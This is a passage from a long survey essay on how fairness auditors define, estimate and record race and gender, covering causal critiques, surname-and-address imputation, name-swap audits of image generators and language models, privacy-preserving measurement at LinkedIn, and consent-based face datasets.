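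The symmetry is also partly deliberate. Discrimination law generally protects everyone from unequal treatment because of race or sex, not only members of disadvantaged groups, and an auditor who built a view of history into the formula would have to defend that view to people who disagree. It seems better to use the equations to find differences and to argue separately about what those differences mean. Hanna and colleagues are closer to this position than their criticism might suggest, since they support disaggregated evaluation when it is used to describe a system's errors, not to set a target of equality.

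### Changing race and nothing else

Statistical criteria show that rates differ but not why. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations that people might judge very differently can produce identical statistics, so no test based only on decisions, outcomes and group labels can distinguish them. Many researchers have therefore turned to causal models to ask what would have happened to a person if their race or sex had been different.

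The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men who applied but only 35% of women. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for the number of applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this as a diagram with arrows from sex to department, from sex to admission and from department to admission, or in equations:

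department = *f*(sex)

admission = *g*(sex, department)

To isolate the direct effect of sex, a researcher imagines sending every application to the mathematics department, then compares the results if every applicant had written "male" on the form with those if every applicant had written "female". This assumes modularity, which means that a researcher can change one causal link without altering the others.

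Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex as a social category violates modularity, the assumption that each causal relationship can be changed without altering the others. A causal diagram treats sex as a trait inside a person that exists first and then produces social effects. They argue that many of these effects are part of the category itself, much as a banknote's power to buy things is part of what makes it money rather than a result of its being money. If people's ideas about which subjects suit women are also part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, nobody can hold those ideas fixed and change only sex.

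Kohler-Hausmann makes the same argument about race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how people treat a White man. She argues that experiments that vary the name on a résumé similarly change only a sign of race, and that this sign alters the meaning of everything else on the page. For example, an employer might see a year without work as travel on one résumé and as unreliability on the other. On her view, the experiment therefore does not compare two people who are identical except for race.

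She argues that calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it, so researchers need an account of what the racial category consists of and what fairness requires. She does not conclude that discrimination cannot be shown.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race is constructed but think that causal research is still possible if scholars separate race into its components. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these components. Researchers can measure what happens when a decision-maker sees one racial cue, or compare people within one racial category who differ in something changeable, such as their neighbourhood.

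This approach fits how many experiments work, but the result depends on which part of race, or "stick," researchers study. In lecture slides also titled *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) report that about 90% of Americans named Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those named Jefferson, so "Washington" signals race to employers more clearly. They also cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial categories did in Haiti, while categories mattered more in Guatemala. Wasow and Sen call the method a "partial solution" to the problem that researchers cannot manipulate race. It can show what one part of race does in one setting, but adding up such results would not give the effect of race as a whole, because the parts change one another's meaning.

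Others try to avoid the problem by changing the cause under study. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the decision-maker's perception of race, which begins at a definite moment and can be changed in an experiment. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that an employer's perception today cannot explain why past discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications. He prefers to say that the résumé experiment changes a signal of race, the applicant's name. Because employers can infer something about race from the name, a difference in replies is evidence of racial discrimination, and this can be true even if race is socially constructed.

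Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have since extended their objection to cover perceived race, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* takes the middle position that researchers can reasonably decline to judge whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation often do not hold.

The dispute matters most to software auditors when they decide what to hold fixed. Suppose an auditor changes "Black" to "White" in an applicant's file, leaves the address and school as they were, and gets the same decision. This shows only that the software ignores the race column. It could still be rejecting people because of where they live. Under Sen and Wasow's approach, the auditor would vary the address too, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that holding it fixed may remove part of what the auditor set out to test.

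The critics are persuasive that a causal diagram cannot settle which differences count as discrimination. At Berkeley, the admissions gap between men and women is nine points or roughly zero, depending on whether applicants' choice of department justifies the gap, which is a moral question. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, suggest that researchers make such judgements explicit by stating, before they measure anything, which harm or benefit they mean, which attributes should not affect it, and which differences can justify unequal results. The defenders of causal methods are more persuasive about résumé experiments. If employers call back fewer applicants with typically Black names, that is strong evidence of racial discrimination on almost any theory of what race is.

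### The case for simple categories

Despite these problems, the law is one good reason to keep a short list of races and genders. Chen and colleagues list race, colour, religion, sex and national origin among the protected classes in both of the American fair lending laws they examine. Testing for compliance with these laws, as with the European ban on ethnic discrimination, requires groups that match the law. But colour is listed separately from race, so these laws also give lenders a reason to consider skin tone.

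*Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, describes a consensus among researchers that removing race from a model does not prevent bias, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. Without racial data, the bias is harder to detect and in some cases gets worse. People whom a crude label describes badly may still be better off if software is tested for bias using that label than if it is not tested at all.

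Simple labels are also enough to reveal large disparities. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested its method on two standard research datasets. On one, Adult, one sex received the favourable prediction only 0.078 times as often as the other, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This ratio and the published difference between the rates imply that the system gave the favourable prediction to about 18% of one sex and 1.4% of the other. The ratio for race was 0.386. Correcting any random mistakes in the labels would strengthen the finding, because such mistakes make gaps look smaller than they are.

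Crude labels are much less useful for showing that a system is fair than for showing that it is unfair. When a company reports little or no gap between two broad categories, the system may treat the groups alike, many of the labels may be wrong, or the harm may fall on a subgroup within one category.

The strongest practical argument for broad categories is the wide margin of error for small groups, which gets wider still when an auditor compares one group with another. In the bank example, the measured rejection rates were 29% and 22%. If the auditor has *n*₁ people labelled Black and *n*₀ labelled White, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly:

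0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / *n*₁ + 0.22 × 0.78 / *n*₀)

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The table shows the result for three sample sizes.

| People labelled Black | People labelled White | Measured gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 7 points | 1.6 to 12.4 points |
| 200 | 500 | 7 points | −0.3 to 14.3 points |
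| 50 | 500 | 7 points | −6.1 to 20.1 points |

With 50 people in the smaller group, the auditor cannot tell whether the bank rejects Black applicants much more often or somewhat less often than White ones. Wrong labels have also reduced the measured gap from 10 points to 7. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, the auditor needs about twice as many people to detect it. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the three points lost to wrong labels.

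Longer lists of categories also produce more false alarms. Seven races and three genders make 21 groups. If a system treats all of them equally and an auditor tests each one separately at the usual 95% level, the chance that at least one will appear to differ is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The auditor can correct for this with a stricter threshold, but will then miss more real differences, especially in small groups.

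Finally, fairness results are more useful if people can compare them. To tell whether lenders have improved, a regulator needs results for the same groups each year, and a customer choosing between two products needs results for the same groups from both. Dividing people into more groups tends to make the largest gap between groups bigger, so a company that adopted more detailed categories could look worse than a competitor that kept only two.

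These arguments support reporting results in broad groups more than they support collecting only broad labels. An auditor who has recorded 50 South Asian people as a separate group can combine them with other groups when the sample is too small, and separate them again when more data arrive. If the form offered only "Asian", the auditor can recover the distinction only by going back to the people who filled it in.

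## Estimating race and gender when no one recorded them

Often there is no record of people's race or gender because nobody asked. American credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they may not require applicants to state their race. Chen and colleagues explain that lenders can only invite applicants to volunteer it, for checking compliance. Dong and Wang trace the restriction to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which kept the information from lenders who might use it to discriminate on purpose. The restriction also makes discrimination harder to detect.

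Other organisations have similar gaps. American health plans may ask new members about race and ethnicity but not existing ones, and France collects no racial statistics because of its race-blind policy. Even where asking is legal, people may not want to tell a large company their race. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey, but only about 6% of its US members have answered the question about race.

Auditors therefore often estimate the missing labels, for example race from a surname and address, or gender from a first name or photograph. Dong and Wang call any estimate of gender a "prediction" and reserve "imputation" for predictions used only to audit or describe something in the aggregate. Whether a prediction counts as imputation depends on how it is used rather than on the software that produced it. The best-known method for estimating race came from research on healthcare disparities, but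 an advertiser could use the same estimates to target individuals.

### From surname and address to a probability

That method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two kinds of census table. One gives P(*r* | *s*), the share of people with surname *s* who belong to race *r*. The other gives P(*g* | *r*), the share of all people of race *r* who live in place *g*. BISG multiplies the two for each race and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

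P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. One of them lives in a town that is home to 1% of the country's As and 3% of its Bs. Multiplying the surname and town percentages for each group gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.018, gives a probability of one third for A and two thirds for B. B is therefore the more likely group once the address is included, although A was more likely based on the surname alone.

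A B is three times as likely as an A to live in this town, so living there is evidence that a person is B. But the second table does not describe the town's racial make-up. If the country has ten times as many As as Bs, As still outnumber Bs in the town by more than three to one.

The formula assumes that, within each race, surname and place are unrelated. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, which describes LinkedIn's use of BISG, acknowledges that this is probably false. For instance, the surnames Nguyen and Patel both suggest the category "Asian or Pacific Islander", but Vietnamese and Indian families may well live in different towns.

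The census tables also determine which dimension of race BISG estimates. Because people mostly classify themselves in the census, BISG estimates self-classified race, in one of six exclusive categories, rather than the race a loan officer would perceive on meeting Ari Mendoza.

### What a single label does to the estimate

BISG produces a set of probabilities for each person, but auditors commonly reduce it to one label. Some choose the most likely race. Others assign a label only if its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and leave everyone else out.

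Labeling each person with their most likely race can leave a group out of the results entirely. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 40% probability of being Black and a 60% probability of being White. About 400 of them are Black, but this rule labels all 1,000 White. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) found that a prominent commercial supplier of voter data, which labels people this way, undercounted Black voters in North Carolina by 28.2 percentage points. That figure must be relative to the number of Black voters, because they make up less than 28% of the state's electorate. The paper also shows that choosing everyone's labels jointly, instead of one person at a time, can remove the undercount with little loss of accuracy for individuals.

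For measuring disparities, Chen and colleagues propose using no labels at all. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. If *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s probability of being in a group, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the bank approved them and 0 if not, the group's estimated approval rate is:

(sum of *p*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ) / (sum of *p*ᵢ)

Weighting gives the correct approval rates in the example of the bank that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the shares of the two groups in each neighbourhood, the estimated rates are 70% and 30%. Labelling people by neighbourhood turned that true gap of 40 points into 100. In the other example, where the bank favoured the disadvantaged group at each income level, weighting gives a gap of about 18 points, compared with a true gap of 10 and a gap of 46 from single labels.

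However, weighting can hide large disparities. Suppose a neighbourhood is half Black and half White, surnames there don't help predict race, and a bank approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Everyone has a probability of 0.5 for each group, so the estimated approval rate is 70% for both and the gap disappears. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. If a lender treats Black applicants worse than White neighbours with the same surname, the estimated gap is too small, even though this is the kind of lender an auditor would most want to catch.

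Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that listed the applicant's race. The public data omit surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. For example, they gave every applicant from one Alabama tract an 86% probability of being White and a 10% probability of being Black.

Using single labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The label "Black" went only to people in heavily Black tracts, whose applications were approved less often than those of Black people elsewhere. Weighting understated the same gaps, so the true gaps lay between the two estimates, but this may not hold in other data.

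Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the gaps more. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is safer, since the error at 50% was smaller only because two opposing biases partly cancelled out.

### The auto-lending dispute

These errors became a political issue in the United States after the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans. Chen and colleagues report that the method supported a $98 million fine against a major lender. Critics called the estimates statistically invalid. Researchers had tested BISG against recorded race in mortgage data and found that it seemed to exaggerate disparities.

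Chen and colleagues' results give the critics some support by showing how a common way of using such estimates can inflate a gap. In the mortgage data, however, the method overstated real differences. The mortgage results also don't show how large the error was for car loans, where the applicants, lenders and decisions differ. If a car dealer charged Black customers more than White customers with similar names and addresses, estimates based on names and addresses could have missed much of the difference.

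Dong and Wang emphasise who made the accusation, describing the critics as companies and political actors who wanted to limit the regulator's powers. They warn that demands for statistical correctness can become a political weapon. That is a reason to examine the critics' motives, but it does not answer their argument, because a lender facing a large fine can reasonably ask how far the estimate might be wrong. The regulator's best response would have been to publish results from several methods and state the direction in which each was likely to err.

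### Illegitimate but sometimes valid

The dispute over car loans was about accuracy, but estimates of gender also face the objection that nobody should make them at all. Dong and Wang accept that objection, but they also think researchers have found real disparities by using predicted gender. To reconcile these views, they distinguish validity, which is whether a measurement captures its concept, from legitimacy. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having others respect it. An oppressive state that identified a persecuted group with perfect accuracy would be making valid but illegitimate classifications.

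In their view, every prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree. It assigns someone a gender from outside, leaves some genders out of its labels, and reinforces norms, such as the idea that long hair means a woman. People can challenge one another's expectations in ordinary life, but a classifier applies the same boundary between genders until its developer changes it.

In Dong and Wang's argument, "always illegitimate" is a presumption against predicting gender that a strong enough reason can overcome. They draw on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that any restriction of a right needs a justification but that only an unjustified restriction violates the right.

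Whether a gender estimate can be valid depends partly on the kind of sexism under study. Dong and Wang use the trans writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who defy gender norms and includes transphobia and homophobia. A man who harasses women in the street acts on the gender he perceives, so a non-binary person whom he takes for a woman may suffer traditional sexism. Perceived gender is the relevant variable in such cases, and an observer or a program can estimate it. Trans women can face both kinds of sexism at once, so measuring traditional sexism can help them too.

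Imputation is much worse at revealing oppositional sexism. If a program sorts everyone into women and men by how closely they match the norms for each, the people who suffer for matching neither do not appear as a group. Dong and Wang call imputation unsuitable here, though they allow that software able to recognise signs of nonconformity might detect some oppositional sexism. Such software would also help anyone who wanted to single out gender-nonconforming people.

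Their conditions for using imputation are strict:

- It must bring a benefit that no reasonable alternative could, such as linking the data to records in which people stated their own gender. A valid measurement that changes nothing does not count as a benefit.
- The estimate must have a narrow target, such as "perceived gender based on a résumé", and researchers should build it from suitable data, for instance by asking recruiters how they read the names.
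- Researchers should report only aggregate results and calculate them from probabilities, not single labels.

Keyes, who rejects gender recognition on principle, would probably object that these conditions leave the decision to the people who want the data. Researchers can easily persuade themselves that an alternative is unreasonable because it is slow or expensive. Dong and Wang reply that refusing to estimate also harms women if discrimination against them goes unnoticed as a result. Their argument is convincing for a regulator with no other source of data, but it does little to justify estimation by a researcher who could have sent out a questionnaire.

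### Generated images, films and names

Dong and Wang apply this test to three common uses of imputation. The easiest to defend is checking whether an image generator draws doctors as men and nurses as women. A generated figure has a perceived gender but no gender identity, so labelling it misgenders nobody. Labelling the pictures still reinforces ideas about what a woman looks like. Some researchers reduce this problem by grouping similar pictures instead of classifying each one as male or female.

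Measuring how long women and men appear on screen in films is harder to justify, because the actors are real people. Dong and Wang discuss two studies that relied mainly on faces, although audiences also hear voices and dialogue. One study had an "androgynous" label, but it covered both moments when several genders were on screen and cases where the software's classification was uncertain. Identifying the actors and looking up their biographies or character descriptions would probably be more valid, though it requires face recognition, which also raises ethical concerns.

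The third use is guessing gender from first names, for example to compare how often researchers cite women and men. Gautam, Subramonian, Lauscher and Keyes criticised this practice in a 2024 paper. According to Dong and Wang, the four critics consider it unacceptable for real people and marginally acceptable for invented names in tests of language software, but warn that it can still "entrench hegemonic folk theories of names and people's identities."

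Gautam and colleagues also doubt that the results are valid. Names do not correspond exactly to genders, and researchers often mix up different aspects of gender, such as sex assigned at birth and identity. Checking the guesses requires self-reported data, and a method that is accurate for one set of people may not be accurate for another. The categories a study uses also affect what it can find.

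Dong and Wang think researchers can reduce most of these problems by using probabilities instead of exact matches, and by limiting a study's claims to the gender that a particular audience would perceive from a written name. Gautam and colleagues concede that validity is stronger when claims are limited this way. The audience matters because the same written name can suggest different genders in different languages. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but it is also a romanised spelling of a Chinese character common in women's names. Dong and Wang accept that the problem with categories remains, but reply that every study of discrimination shares it.

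This defence works better for a study of how recruiters react to names than for a study of who gets cited. To find out whether women publish less than men, researchers need to know the authors' own gender, and a name is only a rough guide to it.

### Sorting generated faces by race

Researchers now use similar methods to test AI systems for racial bias. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three image generators with 150 prompts that did not mention race. Each prompt asked for a person with a certain occupation, home town or region, or surname, because American courts already accept evidence of discrimination based on such details. Each model generated 100 portraits per prompt.

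They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort every face into "EXACTLY ONE category": White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. They compared the results with US census figures using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They also measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

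| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from census shares | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| White faces compared with census | Too many | Too many | Too few |
| Black faces compared with census | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| Average lightness of faces classified as Black | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |

Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, produced only 172 faces that Gemini classified as Black. It fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones, so its ranking depends on whether an auditor counts racial categories or measures skin tone.

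Two members of the research team checked 300 of the labels. They agreed with each other slightly more than with Gemini: Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two of them and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. Agreement was much weaker for the Hispanic category, at 0.463 on a related measure. Most of those disagreements were between Hispanic and White, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for faces that the human checkers called White. Mucher and colleagues therefore describe their Hispanic results as unreliable. The finding that Black faces were underrepresented is more convincing, because the shortage appeared in all three models and was often large.

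Forcing each face into one category also makes the comparison with the census less exact. The census records how people classify themselves, while Gemini classifies faces by appearance. Suppose 20% of people with a surname identify as Hispanic, and Gemini would label half of them White. A generator that drew this population perfectly would still score a distance of 0.1 instead of 0. This mismatch may account for part of each score in the table, though it is unlikely to explain the large differences between generators.

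Dong and Wang's main objection to prediction is weak here because no real person receives a label. Mucher and colleagues also don't assume that pictures should match the census. For example, about 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues let schools and other buyers decide whether pictures of lawyers should match that figure.

### Names that signal more than race

Tests of decision-making software often present the same application under different names, as the résumé experiments did. This avoids having to guess a real person's race, but the test depends on what the names suggest to the person or software reading them.

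In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used this design to test language models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 48 fictional profiles with no information about race, gender or age. They then gave each profile six names in turn, using one man's and one woman's name typical of each of three groups, White, Black and Hispanic Americans. Four models, three of them from Anthropic, made 7,909 decisions. Some instructions told the models to decide directly, while others told them to reason first or simulate a panel discussion.

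The researchers also asked ten volunteers what the 30 names alone suggested to them. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also read other things into the names.

| Names typical of | Rated lower in social status | Rated foreign-born | Familiarity, from 1 (rare) to 5 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 0% | 0% | 3.95 |
| Black Americans | 56% | 0% | 3.01 |
| Hispanic Americans | Not reported | 95% | 3.95 |

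The researchers recruited ten volunteers, who are not a representative sample, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If a model treats "Lakisha Washington" differently from "Emily Walsh", it may be reacting to race, presumed class, familiarity or all three. Morla and colleagues do not interpret any result for the Hispanic names as an effect of race, because those names also suggest immigration.

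An applicant called Lakisha is no better off if the model rejected her because her name sounded poor rather than Black. Kohler-Hausmann argues that such associations are part of what race means in the United States. But someone who wants to correct the model needs to know which association it uses. To find out, they would have to test names that suggest the same class but different races.

Morla and colleagues found little evidence of discrimination. Of 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, four showed a consistent ordering of the six groups after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and in each, contrary to expectation, names typical of White men scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. In one of the four, the model advanced 50.0% of applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

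These effects are small, and with only five names per group, they could come from the particular names rather than from race. The experiment would probably have detected a large bias but could easily have missed a moderate one, so the lack of a consistent effect in the other 30 combinations does not show that the models were fair.

An earlier draft had reported a substantial disparity, which turned out to be a statistical artefact. Language models often give different scores to the same application on different runs. The researchers had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same input. Six random numbers are usually more spread out than two, so the first gap would tend to be larger even if the names made no difference. With normally distributed noise, it would be about 2.25 times as large on average, and the draft had reported a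 ratio of roughly 2.4. The gap between the six groups should instead be compared with the spread of six runs of the same input. Any audit that compares many groups needs a similar correction, or adding categories will create the appearance of bias.

### Measuring disparities without labelling anyone

A company that estimates the race of its users creates a sensitive file that others could steal or misuse. LinkedIn now measures racial disparities in its own systems without keeping such a file or assigning anyone a single race. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, it divides the work between a testing team, which handles the race estimates, and a product team, which holds the results of the system under test:

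1. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities and combines them with the answers from the voluntary survey. It first replaces about 5% of those answers at random, so that nobody can be certain what a particular member said. It also lowers very high probabilities, so that survey answers do not stand out from estimates.
2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, one after the other. The encryption gives the same result in either order, so they can match their records without seeing each other's lists. They then delete the IDs.
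3. The product team encrypts its results with a method that allows addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers. The testing team weights these results by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts only the final figures for each group. The system then deletes all data about individual members.

The final figures are the weighted averages that Chen and colleagues proposed, which don't require assigning any member a single race. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of being Black, and the system served the first and third well. The estimated rate of good service for Black members is (0.8 + 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

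LinkedIn has published results for two systems. For a system that ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members as a single group with everyone else, because using six groups would have left too little data for some comparisons. It found no significant sign that the system ranked either group unfairly in the top six positions. For a system that recommends items to members, it kept the six groups and found no significant differences in recommendation quality.

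These findings are weaker evidence of fairness than they may appear. Many members have names and addresses that fit several races, so they count towards every group and pull the averages together. Weighting also hides unequal treatment of people with the same surname and address. LinkedIn looks for groups whose confidence intervals do not overlap, a test that can miss statistically significant differences when the intervals overlap slightly. The intervals also reflect only sampling error, not mistakes in the race estimates.

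The tests also leave out members outside the United States and members in some states with stricter privacy laws. In the recommendation test, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because the included members were not typical.

LinkedIn checked its estimates against members' answers to the survey. Adding first names to BISG did not meaningfully improve the estimates, but leaving out addresses made them worse for smaller groups. This check also has limits, because people who volunteer their race differ from those who do not.

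The encryption could work anywhere, but the race estimates depend on American census tables and on categories that most American institutions share. European countries collect different data on ethnicity and define groups differently, so a company there would first have to decide which groups to estimate.

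## Recording, correcting or removing the labels

LinkedIn has to estimate race because few of its members have told it their race. People who build a new dataset can avoid this problem by asking each person their race before collecting any pictures. If they can't ask, they can use the label only to record how a person looks to a stranger, let people correct it, or leave it out.

### Asking the people in the pictures

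Meta, the company that owns Facebook, paid adults in seven countries to record videos of themselves for testing AI systems. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos, about 674 hours, of 5,567 people from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, Vietnam and the United States. Participants reported their own age, gender, disability status and physical attributes. They could skip any of these questions, and they can withdraw their data at any time. Trained annotators labelled skin tone and the pitch of each voice. They judged pitch from the sound alone, so that a speaker's apparent gender would not influence them.

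The first version of the Casual Conversations dataset offered the gender options "male", "female" and "other". For *Casual Conversations v2*, Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues (2022) reviewed government forms and survey guides before designing a new question. Its options were cis man, cis woman ("cis" means not transgender), transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary, "prefer not to say" and a free-text box. They decided against a complete list of genders because long lists tire people out, and they avoided the word "other" because it can sound negative.

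Most participants identified as cis men or cis women, so even with a better question about gender, tests on transgender and non-binary people will have wide margins of error.

Hazirbas and colleagues deliberately left race out. They cite Roth's argument that race has several dimensions and note that countries define it differently. This is a serious difficulty for a dataset that covers both Brazil and India, since few racial categories would make sense in both. They also argue that visible attributes are more accurate than race for testing visual models, and that skin tone, location and language together are a good enough basis. A later dataset gives some reason to doubt this claim about how models behave.

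### Pronouns, ancestry and skin colour

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants chose from six pronoun categories, 20 ancestry subregions and six skin tones on the Fitzpatrick scale, according to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked for pronouns because people usually share them in public, whereas sex and gender identity can be sensitive. They asked for ancestry because it is more stable across countries than racial categories.

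This form would suit Ari Mendoza much better than FairFace's list, because Ari could select both Southeast Asia and South America, and Xiang and colleagues would count Ari in both groups. Participants reported their ancestry once but their pronouns for each photograph, because pronouns can change. The companies that checked the data were told not to correct either. For visible traits such as eye colour, checkers could add a second opinion but not overwrite the first, and the dataset includes both.

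Xiang and colleagues used these labels to test a range of computer vision models. The models' accuracy varied much more between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of the two. The table shows the groups on which two programs that locate faces did best and worst.

| Face detector | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | she/her, skin type I, Asian ancestry | he/him, skin type II, African ancestry |
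| MTCNN | she/her, skin type II, African ancestry | he/him, skin type IV, European ancestry |

RetinaFace's best and worst results would both have fallen in the "lighter" of Buolamwini and Gebru's two skin-type groups. An audit that recorded only skin tone could have missed the gap between them, which weakens Meta's case for leaving out everything resembling race.

Part of the larger gap may come simply from splitting people into finer groups. To find the best and worst groups, Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. These precautions make chance a less likely explanation, but the groups are still small. Pronouns, age, ancestry subregion and skin tone together produce 1,234 combinations, with a median of nine images each.

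The detailed labels also helped explain some gaps in accuracy. Three face verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use she/her. Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. RetinaFace did worse on people who use he/him, partly because more of them were bald. A developer who knew only about the gender gap might collect thousands more pictures of women instead of training the model to cope with changes of hair.

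The extra labels also helped explain conflicting results. Programs that detect whole people were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, another test set. The difference in FHIBE seemed to depend on how much of the body was visible. When the researchers looked only at pictures showing most of the body, one widely used detector showed no significant difference by skin tone.

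### The price of consent

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, but kept only 10,318 of them. That is about $30 per published image, or about $74 including another $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and the data platform. Neither figure covers the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. At about $30 each, FairFace's photographs would have cost more than $3 million. Such prices are affordable for a large company's test set but far too expensive for the hundreds of millions of pictures used to train image models.

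Paying people can also encourage fraud. Participants submitted pictures from home, and suppliers paid more for groups that were hard to find, which gave some people a reason to submit photographs of someone else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14, which suggests that about 3.5% of the people still in the dataset were suspect. Removing the images also changed the dataset's make-up, because they more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

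Hutiri and Hoag (2025) write in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the project accepts participants' own answers about details such as pronouns, which nobody can check from a picture. They add that participants had to pass a short English test, and that the project excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four American states, including California and Texas. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe only 4.4%. FHIBE is therefore a poor sample of the world's population, though it includes many people whom other datasets neglect.

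Pictures that people agree to share also tend to be easier for software to analyse. Participants usually stand near the centre of the frame and close to the camera, and many models did better on FHIBE than on pictures collected from the web. Error rates measured on FHIBE may therefore be lower than those in ordinary use.

Self-reports also leave out observed race and perceived gender. For those, someone still has to label the picture.

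### Labelling only what a stranger sees

Open Images, a large collection of web pictures, originally had separate classes for people of different genders and ages. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) merged these into a single class, "person". Annotators drew a box around each person and recorded "perceived gender presentation" and perceived age range as separate attributes. A program can therefore learn to find people without learning to sort them by gender, and testers can still compare how often it misses people who look feminine with how often it misses people who look masculine.

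*Data Cards* (2022), which proposes a standard summary sheet for datasets, uses this collection as an example. The sheet describes the gender labels as a third party's judgement from visual cues, which may differ from a person's identity. The options are "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". Annotators used "unknown" for 39.5% of people, so comparisons between the feminine and masculine groups leave those people out. Using "unknown" seems better than forcing a guess about someone whose face is hidden, but it is not a category for non-binary people.

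Researchers who name a label carefully do not always use it carefully. *VisoGender* (2023) tests whether models that handle pictures and text match people with the right pronouns. The researchers had no contact with the people pictured and could not know their pronouns, so an annotator labelled each person as masculine or feminine from their face, clothes and hair. The researchers acknowledge that presentation is a spectrum and that an annotator's biases affect the choice. But the test still uses these labels to decide which pronouns are correct. If an annotator labelled a short-haired woman as masculine, a model that correctly called her "she" would be marked wrong.

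Porgali and colleagues consider it a limitation that the Open Images labels record perceived gender rather than the gender people report for themselves. That criticism is fair if a tester wants to know how software treats women, but it matters less if the tester is worried that software overlooks people who look feminine, whatever their gender.

### Letting people correct the machine

Quaresmini and Zanotti modelled their correction system on ordinary conversation, in which someone who uses the wrong pronoun can apologise and stop using it. The system gives users five seconds to replace a predicted gender. If they type nothing in that time, or anything other than one of the system's three labels, it keeps its prediction.

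This rule undermines the system's purpose. Someone who types "agender" has rejected the label, but the program still returns it. Developers could easily fix this by extending the list or accepting free text. The time limit is a more basic problem, because a user who reads slowly or briefly looks away appears to have agreed.

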